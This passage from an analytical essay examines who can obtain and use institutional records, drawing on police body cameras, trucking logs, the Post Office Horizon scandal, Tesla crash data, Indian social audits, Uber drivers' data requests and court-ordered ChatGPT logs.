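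Most of this change happened after the arrest, when prosecutors and courts decided what to do with the case. Before cameras, a prosecutor often had only the officer's written report. One prosecutor described an officer who justified a stop by writing that a man had made "furtive movements", when the video showed the man just sitting there. Harrington and Shaffer attribute about a quarter of the effect to prosecutors learning from such experiences to trust police reports less in general. The cameras may also have led officers to write more accurate reports.

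This is good evidence that a record can protect the weaker party even if the stronger one keeps it. The police made and stored the footage, but they routinely shared it with prosecutors, and the defence received a copy before any plea negotiations. Both sides had a reason to watch it, and someone who could drop the case saw it. The closest equivalent in the housing case would be a rule that automatically sent the log entry to the claimant and the tribunal before a hearing.

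People who are not defendants have much more trouble getting footage, even in North Carolina. The family of someone killed by police there must ask a judge for a copy. Without a court order, relatives can only ask to watch the footage at a police station, where officials may be in the room and can choose which parts to show. Alabama lets people who appear in a video ask to see it, but they may not copy it, and the police can refuse without giving a reason, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

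ProPublica looked at all the killings by American police in June 2022 that it could identify, 101 in total. It confirmed that body-camera footage existed in 79 of them, but more than a year later the authorities or the families had released it in only 33. When its reporters requested the rest, 14 agencies offered to sell them the footage, for between $19 and nearly $16,000. New York's police department had promised to publish footage of serious incidents within 30 days. It met that deadline in two of 380 cases and released footage late in 62 others.

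A department can also choose which part of the footage to publish. In 2017, New York officers killed Miguel Richards in the city's first police killing recorded by a body camera. The department posted a compilation that ended as the officers fired, then refused a lawyer's request for the rest, partly on privacy grounds, without explaining whose privacy it meant. Privacy can be a genuine reason to withhold footage, since cameras record people in their homes and in distress, but a department that investigates itself also has other reasons to do so.

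Washington, D.C.'s law gives the police less control over footage. The D.C. Council's *Body-Worn Camera Program; reporting requirements; access* requires the mayor to publish footage within five business days of a death or a serious use of force by an officer, unless the injured person or the dead person's next of kin objects. The office that investigates complaints has direct access to recordings. After these incidents, officers may not watch the footage before writing their first report, so they can't adjust their account to fit it.

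Two incidents in 2025 fell outside this law. In both, federal agents fired at residents during traffic stops while Washington police officers' cameras were running. The 51st's *New bill would require more transparency on federal agents operating in D.C* reports that the police department withheld the footage, even from lawyers for one of the men shot at. Brooke Pinto, a city council member, could watch it because of her position but was not allowed to discuss it.

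The council then passed an emergency law that covered the use of force by federal agents. According to a summary by BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, the law applied to incidents as far back as 1 August 2025. The Metropolitan Police Department now has a section of its website for footage released under the law. The police kept the recordings throughout, so their earlier secrecy depended on the access rules and not only on who held them.

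Access rules are still changing, with some proposals to widen access and others to restrict it. Officials in Madison, Wisconsin, are considering a 15-day deadline for releasing footage of police shootings (Police1, *Wis. city officials iron out bodycam implementation after fatal OIS*, 2026). A New Jersey bill would restrict commercial access to recordings, and a transparency advocate warns that it could also make footage harder for journalists and lawyers to get (Janoski, *New NJ bill would restrict access to police bodycam videos*, 2026).

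New York offers some evidence of what an outside investigator can do with footage. Its Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), which is independent of the police, investigates complaints against officers. In the ten years before cameras, it could not determine what had happened in 52 per cent of the complaints it fully investigated. By 2024 this had fallen to 22 per cent, according to City of New York figures. The share of officers it could not identify fell from 21 to 12 per cent.

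Other things could have changed over that period, but a comparison by the CCRB (2020) of cases with and without footage supports the same conclusion. The board upheld 56 per cent of allegations of discourtesy when it had body-camera footage and 19 per cent when it didn't. Without sound, it usually had only the complainant's word against the officer's. Footage can also clear an officer, and a finding either way is more useful to the complainant than no finding.

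Unlike Washington's complaints office, the CCRB had to ask the police for footage. It called the process cumbersome in 2020, and the city's inspector general for the police, OIG-NYPD, argued that the board needed direct access. The board has since become better at getting footage, and obtained it in 93 per cent of full investigations in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). But the police commissioner can still reject the penalty that follows. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum whose power to impose consequences depends on the head of the organisation it judges.

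### Truck drivers' logging devices

Since December 2017, American law has required most long-haul truck drivers to use an electronic logging device, which records when they drive and when they rest. The requirement was meant to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers by enforcing existing limits on working hours. Drivers use the record every day to show inspectors that they have obeyed the law, and they don't have to fight for access to it as people seeking police footage do.

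The device also made drivers easier for their employers to manage. Karen Levy's book *Data Driven*, based on research at truck stops, trade shows and law offices, describes how trucking firms use the devices for additional surveillance and how drivers resist it. A manager who can see that a driver has two legal hours left can keep him within the limit or press him to use every minute. Aviation, by contrast, restricts the use of flight data against pilots.

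Boston University's *New Surveillance Technologies ‘Change the Dignity of Work’* reports on a talk in which Levy listed other technologies for monitoring drivers that are in use or in development, including AI cameras that watch drivers' faces. These may prevent some crashes, but they monitor the driver more closely without changing the schedule that made him tired.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied whether the logging devices made roads safer. They combined millions of driver inspections with records of all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Drivers obeyed the limits more often. The researchers write in Material Handling & Logistics' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the worst breaches fell by about 36 per cent soon after the requirement began, and by more than 50 per cent once inspectors enforced it strictly.

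Crashes did not fall in the same way. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the study found crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among self-employed drivers and by 9 per cent among companies with two to 20 trucks. Unsafe driving also increased most among small and medium-sized companies that had not used the devices before. According to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works, the researchers suggest that drivers began speeding to cover more miles and earn more in the hours they had left.

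There is stronger evidence that the devices failed to make roads much safer than that they made roads more dangerous. According to The Truckers Report, truck crashes averaged 1,717 a week before the requirement and 1,703 under full enforcement, which is almost no change. The average rose to 1,912 during the first months of light enforcement, but that period began in mid-December, so winter weather may explain part of the increase.

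In 2015 the government predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, or about 35 a week. That is only 2 per cent of the weekly total before the requirement, and a change in traffic or weather could easily hide an effect that small. The increases among small companies are harder to dismiss, because large companies, many of which already had the devices, provide a rough comparison. Even so, about five months of full enforcement is a short period, and drivers may have adjusted later.

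Companies could use the devices for extra surveillance partly because they held the records. That doesn't explain the crashes, which seem to have more to do with what the law required the devices to record. The devices recorded the driver's hours but not how much his employer paid him per mile or whether it gave him a realistic deadline. The housing agency's log is also one-sided, since it records the caseworker's pace but not his target.

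The record could sometimes protect a driver from his employer. Pete Allen, an executive at a company that supplies the devices, told Heavy Duty Trucking in 2017 that the rules included several safeguards against coercion. One requires the device to track every mile the truck covers and mark any that no driver has claimed. If a manager told a driver to log out and keep going, those miles would still appear in the record as unclaimed. Allen was describing the rules before they took effect, and it isn't clear how often drivers have used this evidence or whether anyone has acted on it.

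### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is the accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu built for Britain's Post Office. From around 2000, it recorded sales and payments at thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. If a branch had less cash than Horizon's records showed, the Post Office usually expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, often based on Horizon's figures.

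Alan Bates ran one of these branches. Computer Weekly reports that he traced most of an early discrepancy to duplicated entries but could not explain about £1,000 of it. He asked the Post Office what to do and received no reply. He raised it again with each of the five new area managers he had in three years, and asked for access to the system so he could check the data himself. He refused to reset the balance to zero because he thought that would mean accepting a figure he didn't understand.

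Fujitsu kept a more detailed audit record of transactions at each branch, and the Post Office could order extracts from it. Their contract allowed a limited number of requests each year, and further ones cost extra. Sub-postmasters had no right to order the data themselves, so they depended on the Post Office to request it, which often relied on simpler reports instead. In 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions of 39 people in *Hamilton v Post Office* and found that the Post Office had prosecuted many of them without obtaining the audit data.

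Even sub-postmasters who received some of the record had to overcome the English courts' presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A sub-postmaster who suspected a bug therefore needed technical evidence from Fujitsu, which the Post Office was best placed to obtain. But the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it had little reason to look for evidence of a bug that would have undermined its case and its accounts.

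Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters eventually sued the Post Office together. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), known as the Horizon Issues judgment, the High Court examined whether the system was reliable. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who had represented the sub-postmasters, write in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court found numerous problems and ruled for their clients. The Post Office's own account of the findings is similar.

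A paper for a subcommittee of the Post Office board summarised the judgment. The court had found that the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not robust". It also found a "material risk" that bugs in both that version and its successor had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu could also edit a branch's data remotely, and its controls on this were "inadequate". Bugs or remote edits could therefore change a sub-postmaster's accounts without her doing anything.

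The audit data alone might have revealed a duplicated payment, but a sub-postmaster could have studied every transaction and still not recognised a software fault that affected branches across the country. Fujitsu's internal records of known errors were very important in the High Court case because they connected problems at one branch with problems elsewhere. The housing claimant might similarly need the developer's list of known faults as well as her own log entry.

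Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry into the scandal, found in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless continued to treat Horizon's data as accurate. Sub-postmasters lacked information, and some people in the organisation were also using the record to convict them while others there had reason to doubt it.

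In the Horizon case, records also helped to clear the people they had harmed. Fujitsu's documents helped sub-postmasters win their High Court case, that judgment helped to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds more. But this took about 20 years and a group of claimants large enough to pay for experts and lawyers. By then, some sub-postmasters had gone to prison or lost their homes.

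All four possible causes contributed. Fujitsu had custody, the Post Office controlled the requests, and sub-postmasters lacked the expertise to find the bugs. They had a forum in the criminal courts, which could have acquitted them but generally accepted the holder's record. A tribunal with enough power would therefore not necessarily solve the housing claimant's problem. If it presumed that the agency's log was right, she could be worse off than with no record at all.

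### Tesla's crash data

In 2019 a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign in the Florida Keys and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and admitted that he was distracted. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued the company in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

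The plaintiffs wanted the data the Tesla had recorded just before the crash. Tesla said it did not have this data. The plaintiffs recovered a chip from the car and asked a hacker known as greentheonly, who had built a following by recovering data from damaged Teslas, to examine a copy of its contents. According to The Spokesman-Review, he found the data.

He also found that the car had sent the data to Tesla. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes a *Washington Post* report that the file on the chip was marked for deletion and that Tesla had received a copy within moments of the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

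This doesn't prove that Tesla lied. Computers mark files for deletion all the time, and a large company can lose track of what it has stored. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. But whether Tesla was mistaken or lying, the plaintiffs would have gone to trial without the data if they had accepted its answer.

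In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back safety technology. A federal judge later upheld the verdict, according to Neural IT's *$243 Million Tesla Autopilot Fatal Crash Verdict*.

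The recovered data became a key piece of evidence at the trial, but we can't tell from the award alone how much it influenced the jury, or whether jurors were also punishing Tesla for denying that it had the data. The verdict was also unusual, because Tesla had previously succeeded in putting the full blame on drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). In some of those cases the driver may well have been entirely at fault, and a company's data can be the best evidence of that, so complete records would help whichever side was right.

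Custody was the main obstacle in this case, followed by expertise. The plaintiffs already had a forum that could order Tesla to hand over evidence, as courts have since ordered AI companies to hand over chatbot logs. But such an order achieves little if the holder says it has no such record and nobody can check. The plaintiffs could check because the car contained a second copy and they found someone who could read it.

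The housing claimant has nothing like the chip. Suppose the agency told her tribunal that it could not find the entry for ACT-20931. The developer might already have deleted any copy it had, and the payments company never received the caseworker's instruction or the note of her phone call. Without another copy of the instruction and the note, the tribunal would have to decide whether to believe the agency.

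## What happens when people can see their own records

Sometimes an organisation sends people the part of a record that concerns them, or they manage to get it themselves. The best evidence of how much this helps comes from Indonesia, where the government mailed poor households a card showing how much cheap rice they could buy.

### Rice cards in Indonesia

Indonesia's Raskin programme entitled 17.5 million households to buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. In practice, local officials decided who got the rice. Eligible households ended up with about five kilograms and paid 42 per cent more than the official price, so they received only a third of the intended subsidy. Some of the rest disappeared, and some went to neighbours who weren't on the official list, which could be fair because the list left out some poor families. Only 30 per cent of eligible households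 knew they were eligible.

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, tested whether telling households their entitlements would help. They worked with the government to choose 378 of 572 villages at random, and the government mailed cards to eligible households in those villages. Each card listed the household's members and its monthly entitlement. Whether or not their village got cards, village governments were supposed to receive the list of eligible households and post it publicly. Officials therefore had much the same information everywhere, and the experiment mainly changed how much information households had.

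Over the first two surveys, about two and eight months after the mailing, eligible households in the card villages received 26 per cent more subsidy than those in the other villages. Most of the gain came from an extra 1.25 kilograms of rice a month. Ineligible households received no less in total, so the extra rice seems to have come mainly from rice that previously went missing. The gain was worth about 70 US cents a month and raised the share of the full entitlement that the average eligible household received from 32 to about 41 per cent, which still left most of the subsidy undelivered.

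Many of the cards didn't arrive. Eligible households in the card villages were only 30 percentage points more likely to have one than those elsewhere. Postal workers often relied on village leaders to tell them who lived where, and the project's staff sometimes found the cards in a drawer in the village head's office. The 26 per cent average includes households whose card never came, so the effect on those who got one was probably larger.

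The government also varied the cards and the publicity around them:

- **The price.** Some cards included the official price of the rice. These raised the monthly subsidy by about 6,800 rupiah, against 3,200 for cards without the price, though the difference was only marginally significant. Households with the price on their card paid only slightly less per kilogram, but they received more rice. Banerjee and colleagues think that people used the information to bargain, and that an official could more easily give one family extra rice than charge it a special price.
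- **Public postings.** In about half the card villages, a visitor put up posters with the list of eligible households and had an announcement played over the mosque loudspeaker. This cost about $1.40 per eligible household and doubled the gain, from 4,839 to 9,666 rupiah. More cards reached people in these villages, but each card also seemed to do more. Villagers were more likely to think that others had seen the list, which matters if a village head can punish one person who complains but not a crowd.
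- **Who got a card.** In some villages, only the poorest eligible households received one. They gained as much as they did where everyone eligible got a card, but the other eligible households gained nothing detectable, although they were on the same list.

The last result counts against the idea that a few well-informed people will protect the rest, as some economists hoped careful shoppers would do with contract terms. The village heads knew that some residents had learned the rules, but apparently still did not apply them to everyone else.

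Banerjee and colleagues doubt that the cards worked mainly because officials thought the central government was watching them, though that may have played a part. Officials who feared an inspection should have started charging the printed price, but they mostly didn't. The effect was also still there after 18 months, at about 14 per cent, although no extra inspections had followed. By then the government had sent out a new card nationwide for several programmes, which makes the later figure harder to interpret. In the card villages, 18 per cent of village leaders reported protests, compared with 11 per cent elsewhere, so some people were evidently using what they had learned.

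In Indonesia, the central government wanted the households to get their rice, and local officials stood in the way. The housing claimant's position is different because a benefits agency that sent her the log entry would be giving her evidence against itself. The agency couldn't post something so private on a noticeboard, but it could publish how many people it had suspended under version 14, so that she would at least know there were others.

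### Muster rolls in Rajasthan

Rural labourers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had to fight for their records. *People's Right to Information Movement* (Mishra, 2003) describes how poor families in the state's central districts depended on government relief works in the late 1980s. The legal minimum wage was 11 rupees a day, but men usually got seven or eight and women five or six. Officials based pay on how much work they judged the labourers had done. At one site, 140 workers took their own measurements to prove that they had finished the job. The engineer agreed but still offered them six rupees.

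In 1990, labourers and activists in the area founded the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), an organisation of peasants and workers. To find out where the wages were going, it needed the muster rolls, which list who worked on a project and what they were paid. Getting copies of these and the related bills took four years, according to Himal Southasian's *The Public and the Patwari*.

From 1994 the MKSS held public hearings at which organisers read records aloud. According to the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, these readings covered a project's budget, timetable and intended results, and the names of those who had supposedly worked on it. Villagers compared this with what they knew, and could spot the name of someone who had never been at the site or a listed well that nobody had dug.

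An auditor in a distant office could not easily have done this. Mishra describes the false entries as perfectly in order on paper, so only someone who knew the village could see what was wrong with them. Similarly, the housing claimant can spot the problem with the line "no explanation on file" because she remembers making the phone call. Reading the entries aloud also let people who could not read check them, and made the officials responsible hear the answers in front of their neighbours.

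Some of them returned the money. Mishra reports that this happened in many cases, while GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, describes voluntary repayments as an occasional result. Mishra had been associated with the MKSS since it began, so his account is better evidence of how the hearings worked than of how often they succeeded.

Access remained difficult even as the hearings became well known. According to Venkat, the MKSS held a 40-day protest in the town of Beawar in 1996, after the state government failed to keep a promise to let people inspect the records. Another sit-in the following year, in the state capital, lasted 52 days (Jenkins and Goetz, 1999). India later adopted a strong national information law, but a speaker in a talk published by the University of Oxford (2015) said that people often still had to protest to get records, especially when they were challenging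 officials. When they succeeded, they might receive "reams and reams" of muster rolls for a single project.

### Public audits in Andhra Pradesh

In 2005 India passed a law that guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year and required public audits of the scheme. The state of Andhra Pradesh went furthest in carrying out the audits, with help from a former member of the MKSS. In *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, Afridi and Iversen (2014) used the official audit reports to see whether repeated audits reduced corruption.

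The state's auditors request the muster rolls and other documents, then train villagers who are entitled to work under the scheme. These villagers go door to door asking the people on the rolls whether they did the work and got the pay. The team also inspects the sites to check spending on materials. After about a week, it presents its findings at a public hearing, which the officials who run the scheme must attend. The officer in charge then records who was responsible for each confirmed irregularity.

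This gave workers nearly everything the MKSS had campaigned for, but the results were disappointing. Afridi and Iversen followed 300 village councils through up to three audits between 2006 and 2010. The total number of irregularities did not fall. The number involving wages did not change significantly, although the amount of money in each one may have declined somewhat. After adjusting for other trends, irregularities involving materials were nearly three times as common in the second audit as in the first, and more than four times as common in the third. Materials irregularities started low, at about four for every ten audits, but a typical one involved almost three times as much money as a wage irregularity.

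Afridi and Iversen attribute this to officials adapting by switching from wage fraud to materials fraud, a shift Fox also noted. A labourer notices when her pay is short, but she has less reason to care how much cement went into a road and less chance of finding out. In the first round, workers made 80 per cent of the complaints about wages, while the audit teams made 80 per cent of those about materials. By the third round, workers were spotting more complicated frauds, but officials seem to have learned faster than they did.

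Missing expenditure records also became more common. This fits the critics' prediction that once outsiders can read an organisation's records, it will stop keeping the entries most likely to be used against it. It happened even though auditors in Andhra Pradesh treated a missing receipt for official spending as stolen money. That rule should have removed the advantage of losing a document, but it could only do so if someone then made the official pay. English courts did roughly the opposite in the Horizon cases, where they presumed that the computer was right.

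Between 2006 and 2013, the audits in these eight districts found 107,387 irregularities for which they held somebody responsible, involving about 722 million rupees. The authorities recovered 12.8 per cent of the money, about 92 million rupees, with the share ranging from 3 per cent in one district to 35 per cent in another. Fewer than 1 per cent of the irregularities led to a dismissal or criminal action. In 2010 the state set up a unit to follow up the findings, but most of the money was still outstanding three years later.

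The study has two weaknesses that may make the audits look less effective than they were. First, it counts the irregularities that auditors and villagers reported, so some of the increase could be because they got better at finding them. Afridi and Iversen tried to allow for this and found a similar pattern when they used only the audit teams' own complaints, but those teams were learning too. Second, the study has no unaudited villages for comparison. It estimates what second and third audits added to the first, and corruption might have grown much more without any audits.

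Public embarrassment may have changed how some people behaved. Most of the wage irregularities were blamed on the field assistant, a junior employee who usually lived in the village. Senior officials lived elsewhere and had less to fear from an angry meeting. If the housing agency's log became public in the same way, the caseworker would probably feel the consequences before whoever approved version 14.

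### What Uber drivers learned by pooling their files

Uber drivers in Britain used to know what share of each fare the company took, because it was a fixed percentage, most recently 25 per cent. In 2023 Uber began setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. It also stopped showing drivers the fare and barred them from asking passengers about it. One driver who had asked learned that his passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, but he could not tell from a single trip whether this was normal.

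*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combines the records of 258 drivers, who made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained their records under data-protection law through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit.

Average pay, after inflation and before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count the time drivers spent waiting for a trip, which a British employment tribunal had said should be counted. Pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91 on Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting time. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour than before.

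Uber had said that its average share was stable, and in the data the mean was still 25 per cent. But the median rose to 29 per cent, and Uber took more than half the fare on some trips while losing money on others. It tended to take a larger share of the more expensive trips. The amount it kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip therefore rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70, though Binns and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted these figures for inflation. Around the end of 2024, Uber began telling drivers its average share for the week, which is the kind of figure that would hide this pattern.

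The study covers 258 of the country's about 100,000 drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Other things also changed in 2023, including the number of drivers and the demand for rides, so the study can't show that the new pricing caused the fall in pay. It is stronger evidence about how Uber divided the fares, because those figures come from the company's files.

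The researchers spent two years getting this far, on top of Worker Info Exchange's earlier work. The organisation made the requests on each driver's behalf and often needed lawyers or complaints to regulators to get an answer. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, which made little sense without a lot of cleaning. The researchers wrote software to clean the files on a laptop in the organisation's office, and removed names before analysing the data elsewhere. They also asked 15 drivers what was worth measuring, and the drivers' interest in unpaid waiting time shaped the pay figures.

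Uber's files had no number linking each payment to its trip, so the researchers had to match them by time, which an action identifier would have made unnecessary. They also couldn't calculate Uber's share for about a year from February 2022, because the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer contained it. Uber was then changing its payment arrangements after a court ruling, so it may not have meant to hide anything. Either way, the drivers' ability to check their pay depended on how Uber chose to organise its database.

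Worker Info Exchange has since used the findings in its campaigning and policy work. Binns and colleagues do not report that any driver's pay was corrected. The data show only what the new pricing did, so a driver who wanted more money would have to persuade Uber, a regulator or a court that it was wrong.

### Finding out who has looked

The cards and trip files told people what they were owed or paid. Estonia's data tracker, a service on the government's online portal, shows residents which public bodies have used their data from the databases connected to it, and when. If the housing agency were in Estonia and its agent opened the claimant's payroll record in a connected database, she could see this without asking the agency, though she wouldn't learn why her payments had stopped.

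American patients have a narrower right, called an accounting of disclosures. A patient can ask a hospital or health insurer for a list of the times it passed on her medical information in the past six years, and the organisation normally has 60 days to reply. The list leaves out anything shared for treatment, payment or the organisation's own operations, which covers most everyday sharing. It also covers only information that leaves the organisation, so a patient couldn't use it to find out whether a neighbour who works at the hospital has been reading her file.

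Estonians probably use their right more, since looking takes a few minutes and may answer the question they actually have, but the designs alone aren't enough to confirm this. A fair test would compare the number of people who open the tracker, and the number of patients who ask for a list, with how many in each group had some reason to look. Even then, low use wouldn't prove that either right had failed, as the example of trans-fat labels suggests.

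### What the successes have in common

Giving people information about a program does not always improve it. In another Indian experiment, which Banerjee and colleagues cite, researchers showed a 25-minute video about the rural work scheme in 40 villages chosen at random from 150. People learned more about the scheme, but it ran no better. The cases with measured or reported results compare as follows.

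| Case | What people saw | Who helped | Who could put things right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian rice cards | Their own entitlement | Posters and announcements in about half the card villages | Village officials | 26 per cent more subsidy |
| Rajasthan hearings | Bills and muster rolls, read aloud | The MKSS | Local officials, under public pressure | Some money returned |
| Andhra Pradesh audits | Muster rolls and audit findings | State auditors and trained villagers | The state government | Many irregularities found, little money recovered |
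| Uber drivers' files | Their own trips, then the pooled results | Worker Info Exchange and researchers | Uber, or a court | Strong evidence, no reported correction |
| Video on the work scheme | Information about the scheme | The researchers | Local officials | More knowledge, no better service |

A personal stake can't be enough, since people had something to gain in every case, including the failures. But it does seem to affect what they look for. Labourers complained about their wages and mostly left the materials to the auditors.

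A readable record helps, but other people with enough time and skill can make up for an unreadable one, as the Uber study shows. The card may have worked better than the video because it showed the household's own name and an exact amount. This is a guess, though, because the two experiments took place in different countries and programmes.

Group support helped cardholders but wasn't essential. The cards worked even where the government didn't publicise them, and public postings doubled the gain. Drivers needed each other much more, because no driver could tell from their own file how Uber treated drivers in general.

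Having somewhere to take a complaint is the hardest condition to define. Andhra Pradesh had the best formal arrangements, with a public hearing, compulsory attendance and a written finding of responsibility, but recovered only about an eighth of the money. Indonesia's experiment created no new place to complain, yet villagers argued with the officials who handed out the rice and often got more of it. A formal hearing therefore seems to matter less than whether somebody who can fix the problem has a reason to do so.

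The size of the correction may also matter. An Indonesian official could settle an argument by handing over another kilogram next month, without admitting wrongdoing. In Andhra Pradesh an official had to repay money and accept the blame for taking it, and Uber would have had to change how it pays everyone. If this is right, the housing claimant could do fairly well with a log entry that contradicts the agency's reason for suspending her. The agency could restore her payments and call the suspension a misunderstanding about a phone note. It would have much more reason to resist if she used the same entry to challenge version 14.

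## Who has used records of AI systems so far

Most people who have read records of AI systems so far have probably worked for the organisation that keeps them. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work, for purposes such as hiring, purchasing and logistics. 74 per cent said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 47 per cent said it used them to monitor or improve the performance of staff. Only 31 per cent gave legal or regulatory compliance as a reason, and only 11 per cent had received a query or challenge about their records from an outside organisation, such as a client or a regulator.

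### How work changes so that a computer can record it

The survey's title adapts an idea that the computing scholar Philip Agre published in 1993. Agre argued that before a computer can record work, somebody has to reorganise the work into steps the computer can track. He called this "capture".

Agre divided this process into five phases. Suppose the housing agency wants a record of how its caseworkers check people's income. It first studies the job and breaks it into units, such as opening a claim, reading a payroll record and choosing an outcome. It then sets rules for combining the units, such as reading the payroll record before choosing an outcome. Next it makes caseworkers follow those rules, by ordering them to or by giving them a form they can't submit otherwise. Then it installs software to record each step, and the caseworkers start to work with the record in mind. Finally it analyses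 the records, merges them with other data and adjusts the rules. A ten-minute phone call in which a claimant explains her back pay isn't one of the units, so a caseworker who makes the call appears in the record only as having taken longer.

Chappidi and colleagues argue that records meant for accountability have the same effect. One of their examples is office attendance, which some employers measure by counting how often staff tap their entry cards. Some staff responded by "coffee badging", or tapping in and leaving soon after. Amazon then began counting only visits of at least two hours, which meant also recording when people left.

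In the survey, 58 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance and efficiency, and some said that staff had become more careful with customers' details. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One had seen people alter large amounts of data to meet their targets, then change it back after the audit. If an affected person later obtained that record, it would contain false data even though it had been copied accurately.

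The systems affected employees in 88 per cent of responses, and customers or other individual users in 48 per cent. While 41 per cent of respondents said their organisation recorded information about the system's users, only 9 per cent said it did so for other people affected by the results, a group that would include the housing claimant. If this pattern is typical, people like her are often missing from the records, which would protect their privacy but leave them without evidence.

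These figures are rough. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most had no more than five years' experience, and each could report only what they knew or believed about their employer. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 47 per cent figure. People who manage record-keeping may also be more inclined than the people being monitored to call its effects positive. The 11 per cent figure covers queries from organisations, so it doesn't measure how many individuals asked about their own records. The survey covered algorithmic systems in general, and probably few of them were AI agents.

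### Newspapers and 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Outsiders have obtained chatbot records in several ways, and the best-documented cases involve OpenAI's ChatGPT. The people whose privacy was at stake often took no part in the arguments about access.

| Who wanted the record | Who decided | What they could get | Whose privacy was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI | A federal court in New York | 20 million conversations with identifying details removed | Users unconnected with the dispute |
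| Police and other government agencies | Usually a court, then OpenAI | Account details or conversations | The account holder, and anyone they wrote about |
| Employers | The employer | Staff members' exchanges with AI tools | Staff and customers |
| Victims, families and a provincial government after a mass shooting | A federal court in California | Public release of most of the shooter's conversations | The dead shooter, and anyone she wrote about |

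The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission. Other news organisations and authors brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how it used their work, but OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it.

By May 2025 the court had ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered free accounts, most paid personal accounts, and many businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Someone with a free account who had deleted a conversation about an illness therefore had less control over it than a large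 company using ChatGPT Enterprise had over its employees' conversations.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to keep logs it had already set aside. OpenAI said in October that only a small legal and security team could open those logs, and that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

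The plaintiffs separately sought older conversations. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the plaintiffs asked for 120 million in July 2025, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

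In October OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI (2025) had objected that the plaintiffs accepted that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. If so, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were directly relevant. The judges replied that the others could still matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on how people ordinarily used ChatGPT.

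Wang accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but thought three safeguards were enough. The sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the data. Stein also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company (ruling quoted in Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

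The court also ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to a second group of plaintiffs, which OpenAI (2025) complained about in a December filing. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Once a court has accepted that a large log is useful evidence, others with a related claim can ask for it too.

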